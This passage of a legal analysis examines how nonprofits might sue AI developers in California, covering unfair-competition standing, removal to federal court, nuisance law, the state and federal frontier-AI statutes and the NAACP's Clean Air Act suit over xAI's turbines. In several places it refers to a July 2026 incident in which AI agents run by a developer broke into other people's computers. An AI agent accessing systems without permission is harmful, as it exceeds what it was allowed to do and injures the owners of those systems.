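The AI companies can argue that the California rule no longer has a legal basis. Proposition 64 declared that plaintiffs must be injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution", and the US Supreme Court has now said that spending of this kind is not such an injury.

This argument is unlikely to succeed in San Francisco Superior Court, because a state trial judge must follow the California Supreme Court's interpretation of a California statute. That court could reconsider the question, but the nonprofits would have good replies. The court was interpreting the words "lost money or property", which do not appear in Article III. And the voters who adopted the federal test in 2004 presumably meant the test as courts applied it then, when the generous reading of *Havens* was common.

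### Applying the rule to the four nonprofits

Each of the four groups would need evidence of what work it gave up and why, but the case can continue even if only one group can show this.

Public Citizen looks the most like CMA. According to InfluenceWatch's *Public Citizen*, Ralph Nader created it in 1971, and it spent almost $9 million in 2022, so it would be hard to argue that it exists to sue AI companies. It was also working on AI before the July 2026 incident. In August and September 2025, it published a model state law on AI in health insurance decisions and asked two attorneys general to reject a plan to give OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company. It also released a coalition's appeal to the federal Office of Management and Budget not to adopt Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company.

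The group's difficulty is connecting each expense to the conduct it is suing over. An AI agent hacking someone did not cause it to lose time on health insurance rules. Its work on Grok is more closely connected to the conduct at issue. Public Citizen's *New Letter Warns Next Grok ‘Mistake’ Could Be Leaked National Security Files* describes a later letter in which more than 30 organisations and experts asked the same office to decommission the technology as unsafe and untested. Staff time on that letter might support a claim against SpaceX, which now owns Grok, but it is hard to see how Google caused that expense. Under the UCL's wording, each defendant could argue that someone else's practices caused the plaintiff's loss.

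Irreplaceable has a mission that fits the lawsuit much better. It describes itself as a new organisation for AI regulation and wants a "slowdown" to prevent AI systems that pose existential risks. It can also show a purpose besides suing. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* does not mention lawsuits and sets out a campaign to recruit supporters in 2026, form a coalition in 2027 and have binding federal rules in place by January 1, 2030. Irreplaceable is new, as is much of the conduct it objects to. The California Supreme Court noted that CMA's mission "substantially" predated the dispute, but did not say how old a mission must be.

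Diversion of resources is harder for Irreplaceable to show. CMA's staff dealt with Aetna instead of doing other work for members, but Irreplaceable exists to slow AI down, so campaigning for that is its normal work. Its best approach would be to prove that the 2026 incidents changed its plans, for example if organisers it had assigned to people worried about electricity bills and layoffs spent the autumn on an emergency campaign instead.

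Irreplaceable did hold such a campaign, the *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which called on people to walk out on October 20 and had 18 partner groups, including Public Citizen. The companies could answer that a walkout is a way of recruiting supporters, which was already the plan for 2026. They could also call it publicity for the lawsuit, since the groups asked a court for a freeze 23 days later. CMA, by contrast, had been working on Aetna's policy for about two years before it sued. The plaintiff may also not have paid for the walkout. It is the Irreplaceable Education Fund, and if a legally separate sister organisation paid, the fund has not lost that money.

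Heat Initiative started in 2023 with a campaign to make Apple detect images of child sexual abuse stored on its servers. It could probably show a genuine mission that predates the dispute, and any time it spent advising parents about chatbots might well count as a loss. But none of the five practices that Bot Mutiny lists from the complaint is specific to children. Heat Initiative would need to explain how one of these practices, rather than an ordinary chatbot, took its staff away from protecting children.

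The Alliance for Secure AI, which launched in 2025 to warn the public about advanced AI, was active before the July incident and works on the subject of the complaint. But because such warnings are its ordinary work, it must show what else it would have done with the time.

The companies may argue more broadly that these are advocacy groups, and that a threat to their cause does not harm the organisations themselves. The court in *Aetna* left some room for this argument by stressing that CMA serves its members and does not just lobby on abstract issues. But the justices also approved of a 2015 decision about the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which had campaigned for California's ban on selling foie gras. When a Napa restaurant kept serving it, the group spent months trying to get local authorities to enforce the ban, and a court of appeal accepted that effort as a loss. That decision makes it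 difficult to exclude advocacy groups altogether.

A group with little interest in AI might be a better plaintiff than any of the four. Suppose Ortiz's clinic association normally helps members with billing. After the July incident, frightened clinics call, and the association takes two employees off billing for a month to write a guide to protecting patient records from AI agents. Its case would closely resemble CMA's. The association could request an injunction that protects more than clinics, because a plaintiff with standing under the UCL may ask for an order that mainly benefits the public.

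### Which spending would count

The table applies the two rules to expenses an organisation might claim. The UCL column assumes the organisation already had a genuine mission and gave up other work.

| Expense | Own injury in federal court | Loss under the UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the group's server after an AI agent breaks in | Yes | Yes |
| Advising clinics or families that ask for help | Only if the defendant directly disrupted an existing service | Yes, as with CMA's help for doctors |
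| Asking regulators to act | No | Yes, as with CMA's letters |
| Research on AI dangers to inform the public | No | Probably, unless the group was gathering evidence to sue |
| A rally or petition for an AI freeze | No | Uncertain, especially just before a suit seeking the same thing |
| Investigating and drafting the lawsuit | No | No |

It can be hard to tell research from preparation for a lawsuit. In a 2015 California case, a bail agency sued an unlicensed competitor and claimed the cost of investigating it. The court of appeal rejected the claim because the agency had investigated to generate evidence. The Animal Legal Defense Fund also investigated its target, sending someone to the restaurant to order foie gras, but it took its findings to the authorities before suing.

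If the companies file a demurrer, the judge will assume that the nonprofits' account of their spending is true, but the nonprofits will need evidence later. CMA was slightly lucky, because one of its witnesses could not say what the response to Aetna had cost, but the court accepted a later estimate from CMA's general counsel. Timesheets from before anyone had thought of suing would be much safer evidence.

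The same rule may not protect individuals, because the court limited its holding to organisations. It noted that earlier cases rejecting lost time as an economic injury involved people's own unpaid hours. If Ortiz spends her weekends securing the clinic's server, *Aetna* does not establish that she has lost money or property.

### What happens if the companies move the case to federal court

A defendant who moves a case from state to federal court, which lawyers call removal, must show that the federal court has the power to hear it, including that the plaintiff has standing. The AI companies would therefore have to argue themselves that the nonprofits had been injured. After *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the nonprofits' spending would probably not be enough to show this. The companies could instead rely on *Hunt*, which lets an organization sue on behalf of its members, but they would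 then need to persuade the judge that their models put some member of Public Citizen in imminent danger.

The two sides can't avoid the problem by agreeing that standing exists, because a federal judge must check it anyway. If the nonprofits had filed in federal court without standing, the judge would dismiss the case. In a removed case, however, a federal statute says the judge "shall" remand the case, or send it back to state court, if it turns out at any time before final judgment that the federal court lacks jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016), holding that the plaintiff's lack of federal standing was a reason to remand the case rather than dismiss it. A plaintiff in a removed case didn't choose federal court, and the state court may be able to hear the claim.

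Defendants have sometimes removed cases to federal court to try to get them dismissed there. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), a parking company removed a suit over card expiry dates on its receipts, then asked the federal judge to dismiss it because the customers had no concrete injury. The judge agreed, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered the case back to state court and criticised the company's strategy. The Ninth Circuit has recognised an exception that allows dismissal instead of a return to state court when the state court would certainly dismiss the case too, though it has questioned whether that exception is still good law. The exception should not matter here, because *Aetna* gives the nonprofits a real chance in state court.

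The nonprofits would have to argue carefully for a remand. The plaintiffs in *Muha* got back to state court by saying that they had suffered no consequences, and the state judges then held this against them. The nonprofits can avoid that concession by maintaining that they lost staff time while pointing out that federal courts no longer treat such a loss as an injury.

Moving the case to federal court and back could still take months, and the companies could continue training and releasing models in the meantime. If they had no reasonable basis for removing the case, the federal judge could order them to pay the legal costs the nonprofits incurred because of the removal.

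## Which laws give a private plaintiff a claim

Even if a San Francisco judge accepts that Public Citizen lost staff time because of the AI companies, the group must still point to a law that the companies broke and that a private group may enforce. Plaintiffs with obvious injuries have lost because they had no such law. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English, which shut out Spanish speakers like her. She relied on a federal regulation against practices with discriminatory effects. The US Supreme Court did not doubt that the policy affected her, but five justices ended her suit because Congress had not given private people a right to enforce the regulation.

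California courts similarly look for the legislature's permission before letting a plaintiff sue directly under a state statute. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), a card dealer who had to put part of his tips into a pool for other staff sued under a statute that makes tips the property of the workers who receive them. The state supreme court held that he couldn't, because the legislature had given enforcement to a state agency without clearly indicating that workers could sue too. It added that he might still have a common-law claim for the wrongful taking of his property. AI plaintiffs are in much the same position, since the legislature has given them few claims of their own and they must rely on general law.

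### Negligence and threatened harm

To win a negligence claim against a company for releasing a dangerous model, a plaintiff must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach damaged her. In *Budd v. Nixen* (1971), a malpractice suit against a lawyer, the California Supreme Court explained that a threat of future harm does not count as damage. Negligence law mainly decides who should bear a loss, so it gives no claim for carelessness that has hurt nobody.

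The same court relaxed this slightly in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993). Toxic waste from a Firestone plant had contaminated the wells of four people who lived near a landfill. None of them had cancer, but the court allowed people in their position to recover the cost of medical monitoring their exposure made necessary. But those four had already drunk the water, whereas nothing has reached Ortiz's server yet.

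*California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's statute on frontier models, does not change this. Its findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Someone whom a model had already injured could quote that sentence to support a duty of care. Product liability claims, which injured chatbot users have brought, also generally depend on harm that has already happened.

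### Public nuisance and the special-injury rule

Plaintiffs can bring a nuisance claim earlier, because courts may stop a nuisance before it causes harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close its licensed hazardous-waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste. The chemicals had not yet poisoned anyone, but the judges thought a substantial injury was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan would have accepted a lower probability where the threatened harm was severe, which is close to what Sand proposed for standing. California judges may find that reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

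California defines nuisance broadly. Section 3479 of its Civil Code covers anything that is injurious to health, offensive to the senses or an obstruction to the free use of property, if it interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or neighbourhood, or "any considerable number of persons", at the same time. The courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable.

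Section 3493 lets private plaintiffs sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to them. Courts have traditionally taken this to mean an injury different in kind from everyone else's, not just a worse one. In *Venuto v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1971), people living near a factory sued over pollution they said was harming their lungs, and lost because the whole neighbourhood was breathing the same air. In *Birke v. Oakwood Worldwide* (2009), however, a California appeals court let a five-year-old with asthma sue over smoking in the outdoor areas of her apartment complex, and said that people made ill by a public nuisance should be able to sue.

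This rule is a problem for anyone suing over extinction. In federal court, Ortiz could argue that a threat to her own life is personal no matter how many people share it, but under the traditional reading of section 3493, her claim fails because others share the threat. *Birke* helps her only a little, because it concerned someone who was already ill. The threat to her clinic's records is a better basis for a nuisance claim, because most people don't have clinic records at risk. Hugging Face could easily show a special injury from the July attack.

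Public officials don't need a special injury to sue over a public nuisance, so Florida's attorney general can make that claim about ChatGPT without having used it. Governments have also brought the cases that most tested the limits of nuisance law.

### Lead paint and opioids

In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes in the first half of the twentieth century. The companies argued that they had lost control of the paint decades ago, and that it was dangerous only where landlords had let it decay. A California appeals court still held them responsible for a public nuisance. It treated children's safety at home as a right the community shares, and stressed that the companies had promoted the paint for homes while knowing this use was hazardous. Making or selling the paint alone would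 not have been enough for liability. The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion toward removing the danger, but the appeals court limited the order to homes built before 1951, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court took the opposite view of opioids in 2021. A trial judge had ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards the state's response to the addiction crisis, partly because of the company's misleading marketing. The justices reversed the order by five votes to one. They reasoned that nuisance law had traditionally covered the use of property and interference with public rights, such as the use of a highway, and that a manufacturer cannot control a product after selling it. They also feared that the state's theory could make the maker of almost any harmful product liable indefinitely.

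*ConAgra* is the relevant precedent in San Francisco, and it partly helps the AI plaintiffs, because the paint companies disputed what they had known, whereas AI executives have stated their fears publicly. But the paint companies had promoted the use that poisoned children, and AI companies do not advertise their models for breaking into computers. *ConAgra* also does not guarantee that nuisance claims over other products will succeed. In autumn 2021 a California trial judge rejected a nuisance case by three counties and the city of Oakland against opioid makers, because the plaintiffs had not shown that false marketing caused medically inappropriate prescriptions.

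The Oklahoma objection about control applies much better to some AI harms than to others. If a hacker downloads a model and uses it against Ortiz, the developer is in roughly the same position as a drug company whose pills someone has resold. In July 2026, however, OpenAI was running the agents itself and had not sold them to anyone. A judge who fully agreed with the Oklahoma opinion could still find that OpenAI controlled the source of that harm.

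### The UCL's "unlawful" and "unfair" branches

Under the "unlawful" branch of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a plaintiff has a separate claim if she shows that a business practice violates some other law. Lawyers call this borrowing, because the branch has no rules of its own.

A plaintiff can often use California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to sue over violations of a law that private people cannot enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a corporation sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children. The criminal statute banning those sales did not let private people sue, but the California Supreme Court allowed the claim under the UCL. Proposition 64 would bar that plaintiff today because it had lost nothing, but a UCL claim can still be based on such a statute.

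The nonprofits could base a UCL claim over the hacking on section 502 of the Penal Code, which punishes people who knowingly access a computer without permission. Owners of the computers can also sue under section 502 directly, so Hugging Face would not need the UCL. The companies will dispute whether the access was "knowing". A 2025 California statute, AB 316, prevents a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove that somebody had the knowledge the crime requires.

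A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. The California Supreme Court settled what "unfair" means in suits between competitors in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), but not in other suits. Lower courts have since used three tests:

- whether the harm outweighs the usefulness of the practice
- whether the practice offends a policy found in a particular statute, regulation or constitutional provision
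- whether it causes a substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh

The first and third would require a judge to weigh possible catastrophes against possible cures for disease, which few trial judges will want to do. The second is more manageable. The nonprofits could cite SB 53's finding about due care. The companies would reply that the same legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose to make developers publish information rather than make them stop.

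### Borrowing nuisance law through the UCL

The argument that building artificial general intelligence is unlawful relies heavily on nuisance law. A plaintiff who makes this argument may therefore also have to satisfy the special-injury rule.

The plaintiff can argue that she need not show special injury, because the UCL's test of who may sue refers to lost money or property, not special injury. She can also base her UCL claim on section 372 of the Penal Code, which makes it a misdemeanour to maintain a public nuisance, rather than on section 3493 of the Civil Code. The plaintiff in *Stop Youth Addiction* did much the same.

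The companies would rely on *Cel-Tech*, which does not allow a plaintiff to use the UCL to get around a law that bars her claim. A law does not bar a claim merely by failing to mention it. But section 3493 contains an express limit, since it lets private people sue over a public nuisance if they are specially injured, "but not otherwise". The plaintiff would reply that this limit applies to actions for public nuisance, and hers is for unfair competition.

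The California Supreme Court has not resolved this, and both readings are reasonable. A judge might avoid the question by treating the nonprofits' lost staff time as a special injury, since the general public did not share that loss. The same timesheets would then satisfy both rules. The nonprofits would still have to prove that there is a nuisance, which is harder.

### Who may enforce the AI statutes

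California and New York have each passed a statute on the most capable AI models. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A separate California law, SB 243, regulates companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner.

| Statute | Main duties | Penalty or recovery | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
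| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; employees, over retaliation for whistleblowing |
| RAISE Act, New York, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
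| SB 243, California, in force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; have a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; an injunction; legal fees | Anyone whom a violation has injured in fact |

A teenager harmed by a companion chatbot can therefore sue under SB 243, but Ortiz has no direct claim under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 53 may help her most through a whistleblower's lawsuit. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that whistleblowers whose rights are violated can sue and recover their legal fees. A suit by an engineer fired for reporting a danger might bring out evidence that Ortiz could use in her own claim.

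Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI statute allows even the attorney general to ask for a halt simply because a model is too dangerous. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

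### Whether the UCL can borrow SB 53

The penalty section of SB 53, in the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to large developers that fail to publish or transmit a required document or fail to follow their own safety framework. Only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, so a private plaintiff cannot seek it even if the attorney general does nothing about a violation.

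The best precedent for a private plaintiff is *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Congress had let bank customers sue over violations of a federal law on how banks describe their accounts, but later repealed that right. When customers brought UCL claims based on the same violations, the California Supreme Court unanimously allowed them, because Congress had ended one private claim without forbidding states to provide another. A UCL claim based on SB 53 looks easier to bring, because SB 53 reserves the civil penalty for the attorney general and a private plaintiff would seek an injunction. SB 53 also lacks a clause like the one in California's general privacy statute, which expressly prevents people from using its violations as the basis for a private claim under another law.

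The companies could answer with *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988), which held that private people cannot sue insurers under a statute on claims handling. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court confirmed that they can't use the UCL to get around that decision, although they can sue an insurer that breaks another law, such as the false advertising law. The companies might also cite *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System* (2024), in which the same court refused to read the UCL as requiring hospitals to disclose emergency-room fees beyond what detailed regulations demanded, because that would upset the balance in those regulations.

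*Rose* seems to be the more relevant case. *Moradi-Shalal* concerned one insurance statute with its own long history. In *Capito*, the hospital had complied with the rules, while this plaintiff would allege that the company had not complied with the rules that applied to it. A judge could reasonably let the claim go ahead.

A suit over a company's failure to publish a required document might achieve little. The plaintiff must have lost money because of the violation, which is unlikely when the violation is a missing document, and the obvious remedy would be an order to publish it. None of the five practices on Bot Mutiny's list is a failure to publish or report. A suit over a company's violation of its framework has more potential. If the company had promised not to release a model without a certain safeguard, a judge could hold it to the promise. But companies write their own frameworks,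 and a company that feared such suits would promise less.

### Federal bills and preemption

Congress could make most of these arguments unnecessary by giving private people a federal claim or by preempting state law, meaning that a federal statute would override state rules on the same subject. It had done neither by early December 2026. A selective list in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed only one AI statute enacted by mid-June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached a vote of the full House.

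The executive branch has tried to limit state AI laws on its own. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's objection that neither the President nor the commission has this power. EPIC's objection to the order is strong, because a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. The commission's theory is harder to assess until a court has considered it. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado statute, but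 the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any judge ruled.

Some members of Congress want to create private claims. A draft from the office of Sen. Blackburn (R-Tenn.) has sections on developers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers, a "Federal cause of action" and preemption. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would also put a duty of care on AI developers. If a federal claim replaced state claims, its value to a plaintiff would depend on whether the claims she lost were broader. A claim limited to people already harmed would not help Ortiz before an attack.

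The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on officials for enforcement. Its main sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to outside audits. The federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per day for each violation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

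The U.S. House bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would take away some private claims. Only a person who had suffered serious physical injury, or the representative of someone injured or killed, could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. They would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual, and could not see the auditor's documents until the judge had dealt with any motion to dismiss.

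Under the clause, states could no longer impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois statute. If the clause preempted SB 53, a UCL plaintiff could not borrow it, but might try to borrow the new federal duties instead, as the customers in *Rose* did with federal law.

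Nuisance law and the UCL would probably survive, because the bill spares generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Oddly, though, the bill as introduced might give the companies a better defence against a modest request than against a drastic one. An order to stop building more capable models falls outside the three areas, but an order to hire outside auditors falls inside one of them, and the companies could argue that an injunction addressed to them targets AI developers.

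The bill's sponsors are still changing it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their earlier version in June. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

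### *xAI v. Bonta* and challenges to the statutes

Companies can also ask a court to strike down a state's AI law. On December 29, 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, which was to take effect three days later. The law requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data that include 12 categories of information. According to the law firm Goodwin, xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, that the phrase "high-level summary" is too vague, and that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak.

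The compelled-speech argument threatens other statutes the most, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act also work mainly by making companies disclose things. The outcome depends largely on how strictly judges review the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, while California wants rational-basis review, which most laws pass. The trial judge chose a standard in between and refused to suspend AB 2013.

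The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the parties were still filing briefs in summer 2026. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, sided with California in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyer Tyler Whitmer also represents the four nonprofits, filed a brief on the same side. The group's senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, expects the courts to lean towards California, but told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could make companies' duties start and stop unpredictably.

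A broad ruling for SpaceXAI could leave a UCL plaintiff with no valid disclosure duty to borrow from SB 53. It would weaken a claim based on hacking or nuisance much less, because a court order to keep a company's agents out of other people's computers does not compel the company to speak.

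## Citizen suits under environmental statutes and the xAI turbine case

No American statute lets members of the public enforce safety rules for frontier AI models. Environmental statutes have let people sue to enforce pollution rules since 1970, and xAI is now defending such a suit over the power plant that powers its chatbot, Grok. The suit concerns air pollution, not how Grok behaves, but it suggests how a citizen-suit provision in an AI statute might work.

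### How a citizen suit works

The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act follow much the same steps:

1. Officials set a limit. A water permit might cap the mercury a factory may discharge each day, and the factory must test its wastewater and report the results.
2. Somebody notices a violation, often by reading the factory's own reports.
3. She notifies the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then normally waits 60 days.
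4. If the EPA or the state has taken the company to court over the violation and is "diligently prosecuting" the case, she cannot bring her own.
5. Otherwise she sues in federal court. The judge can order the company to comply and impose a civil penalty for each day of violation.
6. The judge can also make the company pay her legal fees.

Penalties go to the US Treasury, not the plaintiff, although a judge in a Clean Air Act case may direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit health or the environment. Without the rule on attorney fees, few people could afford to sue. The Clean Air Act also waives the waiting period before suing when someone builds a major source of pollution without the required permit.

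### Past violations, penalties and reasonable fear

The Supreme Court limited these suits in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987). A Virginia meatpacker had repeatedly violated its water permit between 1981 and May 1984, and two environmental groups sued a few weeks after the last reported violation. The Clean Water Act allows suits against anyone "alleged to be in violation", and the justices read the present tense literally. Citizens therefore cannot sue over violations that are entirely in the past, unless they allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or keep recurring. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to allow suits over past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them.

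Rewording a statute does not remove the constitutional requirement of standing, as *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) shows. A Chicago steel company had failed for years to file required reports on its toxic chemicals. It filed all the overdue forms after an environmental group gave notice that it intended to sue, but the group sued anyway. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing because none of the remedies it sought would relieve its injury. The penalties would go to the Treasury, an injunction would do nothing without a threat of new violations, and a plaintiff cannot create standing by incurring legal costs.

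Two years later, *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* reached the opposite result. Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina and exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When Friends of the Earth gave notice, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, the company paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day before the notice period ended. The trial judge found that this was not diligent prosecution and let the citizen suit continue. He later imposed a penalty of $405,800, though he found no proof that the discharges had harmed the environment.

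Seven justices still found standing, because standing requires injury to the plaintiff, not to the river. Kenneth Lee Curtis, a member of one of the groups that sued, lived half a mile from the plant and said he would like to fish and swim downstream but was worried about the pollution. The Court considered his fear reasonable because Laidlaw was undeniably discharging pollutants into the water. It also held that penalties paid to the Treasury could help him by deterring further violations, since the violations were still going on when the suit was filed, whereas those in *Steel Co.* had already stopped.

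### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. It powered the site with gas turbines before obtaining any air permit. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), there were 16 turbines by August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025, with a capacity of about 421 megawatts. The NAACP, the country's oldest and largest civil rights organisation, gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue. The next month the county granted a permit for a smaller set of turbines, which limits them to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Nitrogen oxides are a main cause of smog and can aggravate asthma.

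The company did something similar for its second data centre, Colossus 2, but put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice president, Brent Mayo, told the state's environmental regulator that the company believed it could install them without permits. Four days later the regulator agreed, reasoning that each turbine would stay on a trailer and be on site for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP, xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 turbines between August and December.

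The NAACP's lawyers, from the nonprofits Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, sent their notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later. They estimated that the plant could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major-source permit. They also estimated that it could emit 19 tons of formaldehyde, against a threshold of 10 tons for a hazardous pollutant. Both figures are estimates of potential emissions, which the law uses to decide who needs a permit, rather than measurements of what the turbines emit.

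A permit would have required the best available pollution controls, which officials choose for each plant after considering cost. The NAACP says such controls could cut nitrogen oxides by 90% or more on the 13 turbines that lack them. Mississippi has since permitted a different plant on the same land, with 41 turbines, 1,200 megawatts of capacity and a limit of 423 tons of nitrogen oxides. That plant could produce more than twice as much electricity as the original 27 turbines, with about a tenth of the nitrogen oxides per megawatt. Its permit doesn't cover any of the original turbines, so it can't have made them legal.

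The lawyers chose members whose circumstances resemble those of Curtis in *Laidlaw*. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A married couple about five and a half miles away use their garden gazebo and invite relatives over less often, partly because one of them has been hospitalized with respiratory problems.

The NAACP wants the judge to shut the turbines down until they have permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum for a single violation lasting from the arrival of the first turbines until the filing of the suit would be about $32 million. xAI's parent, SpaceX, went public in June with the largest initial public offering in history, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), so a penalty of that size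 is unlikely to worry xAI, and losing the electricity would matter more.

The plant seems to have grown since the suit began. When the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction in May, Earthjustice accused xAI of adding more turbines without permits, in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. By October, the NAACP's lawyers estimated the plant's potential nitrogen oxide emissions at more than 5,000 tons a year and said it was still operating.

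### xAI's defence and the government's intervention

xAI argued that the turbines are mobile and so exempt, that it had relied on the state regulator's letter, and that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members. It also argued that citizen suits are unconstitutional because Article II of the Constitution gives the President the power to enforce federal law.

The U.S. Department of Justice went further on the same day, June 15, and asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* notes that the United States had never intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. The department's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that the armed forces depend on Grok. In an attached statement, a military official said Grok had helped US forces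 fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

The government relied heavily on *Gwaltney*, in which the Supreme Court described a hypothetical case where the EPA agreed not to seek penalties from a polluter and citizens then sued for them. The Court thought such a suit would interfere with the agency's discretion. The Justice Department reasoned that if citizens can't second-guess a lenient settlement, they can't second-guess a decision to do nothing.

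This doesn't follow. In the *Gwaltney* example the agency had ordered the polluter to comply, whereas nobody in government had made xAI do anything. The Clean Air Act also lets officials prevent a citizen suit over an emission limit by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently. That rule would have little purpose if officials could dismiss the citizen's case. The government replies that forcing it to prosecute would violate the Constitution. This is a better argument, but it is an argument against the statute as Congress wrote it.

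Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused on October 19 to let it dismiss the suit. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown did not consider herself bound by the state regulator's view. Federal gas turbine rules treat a turbine as stationary if it does not move while operating, even if it sits on a vehicle. On Article II, Brown reasoned that citizens who sue in their own names over their own injuries "are not exercising the federal government's executive power."

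The judge also held that the NAACP had "statutory standing", which is closer to having a cause of action than to having a personal stake. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) stresses that she has not decided whether xAI broke the law. But she removed much of xAI's defence by rejecting the "mobile" exemption.

The constitutional question could easily reach a less sympathetic court. In a 2024 Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil, eight judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, warned in an opinion that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven judges rejected the concern, partly because the government had supported that suit, but the government opposes the xAI suit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the ExxonMobil case in 2025, about 15 years after the plaintiffs filed it.

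### A citizen-suit clause for frontier AI

Suppose Congress required a licence to train or release the most capable AI models, and added this clause:

- Any person may sue a developer that has no licence or breaks a numerical limit in its licence.
- She must give the developer and the licensing agency 60 days' notice, unless the developer has no licence at all.
- She may not sue if the agency is diligently prosecuting the same violation.
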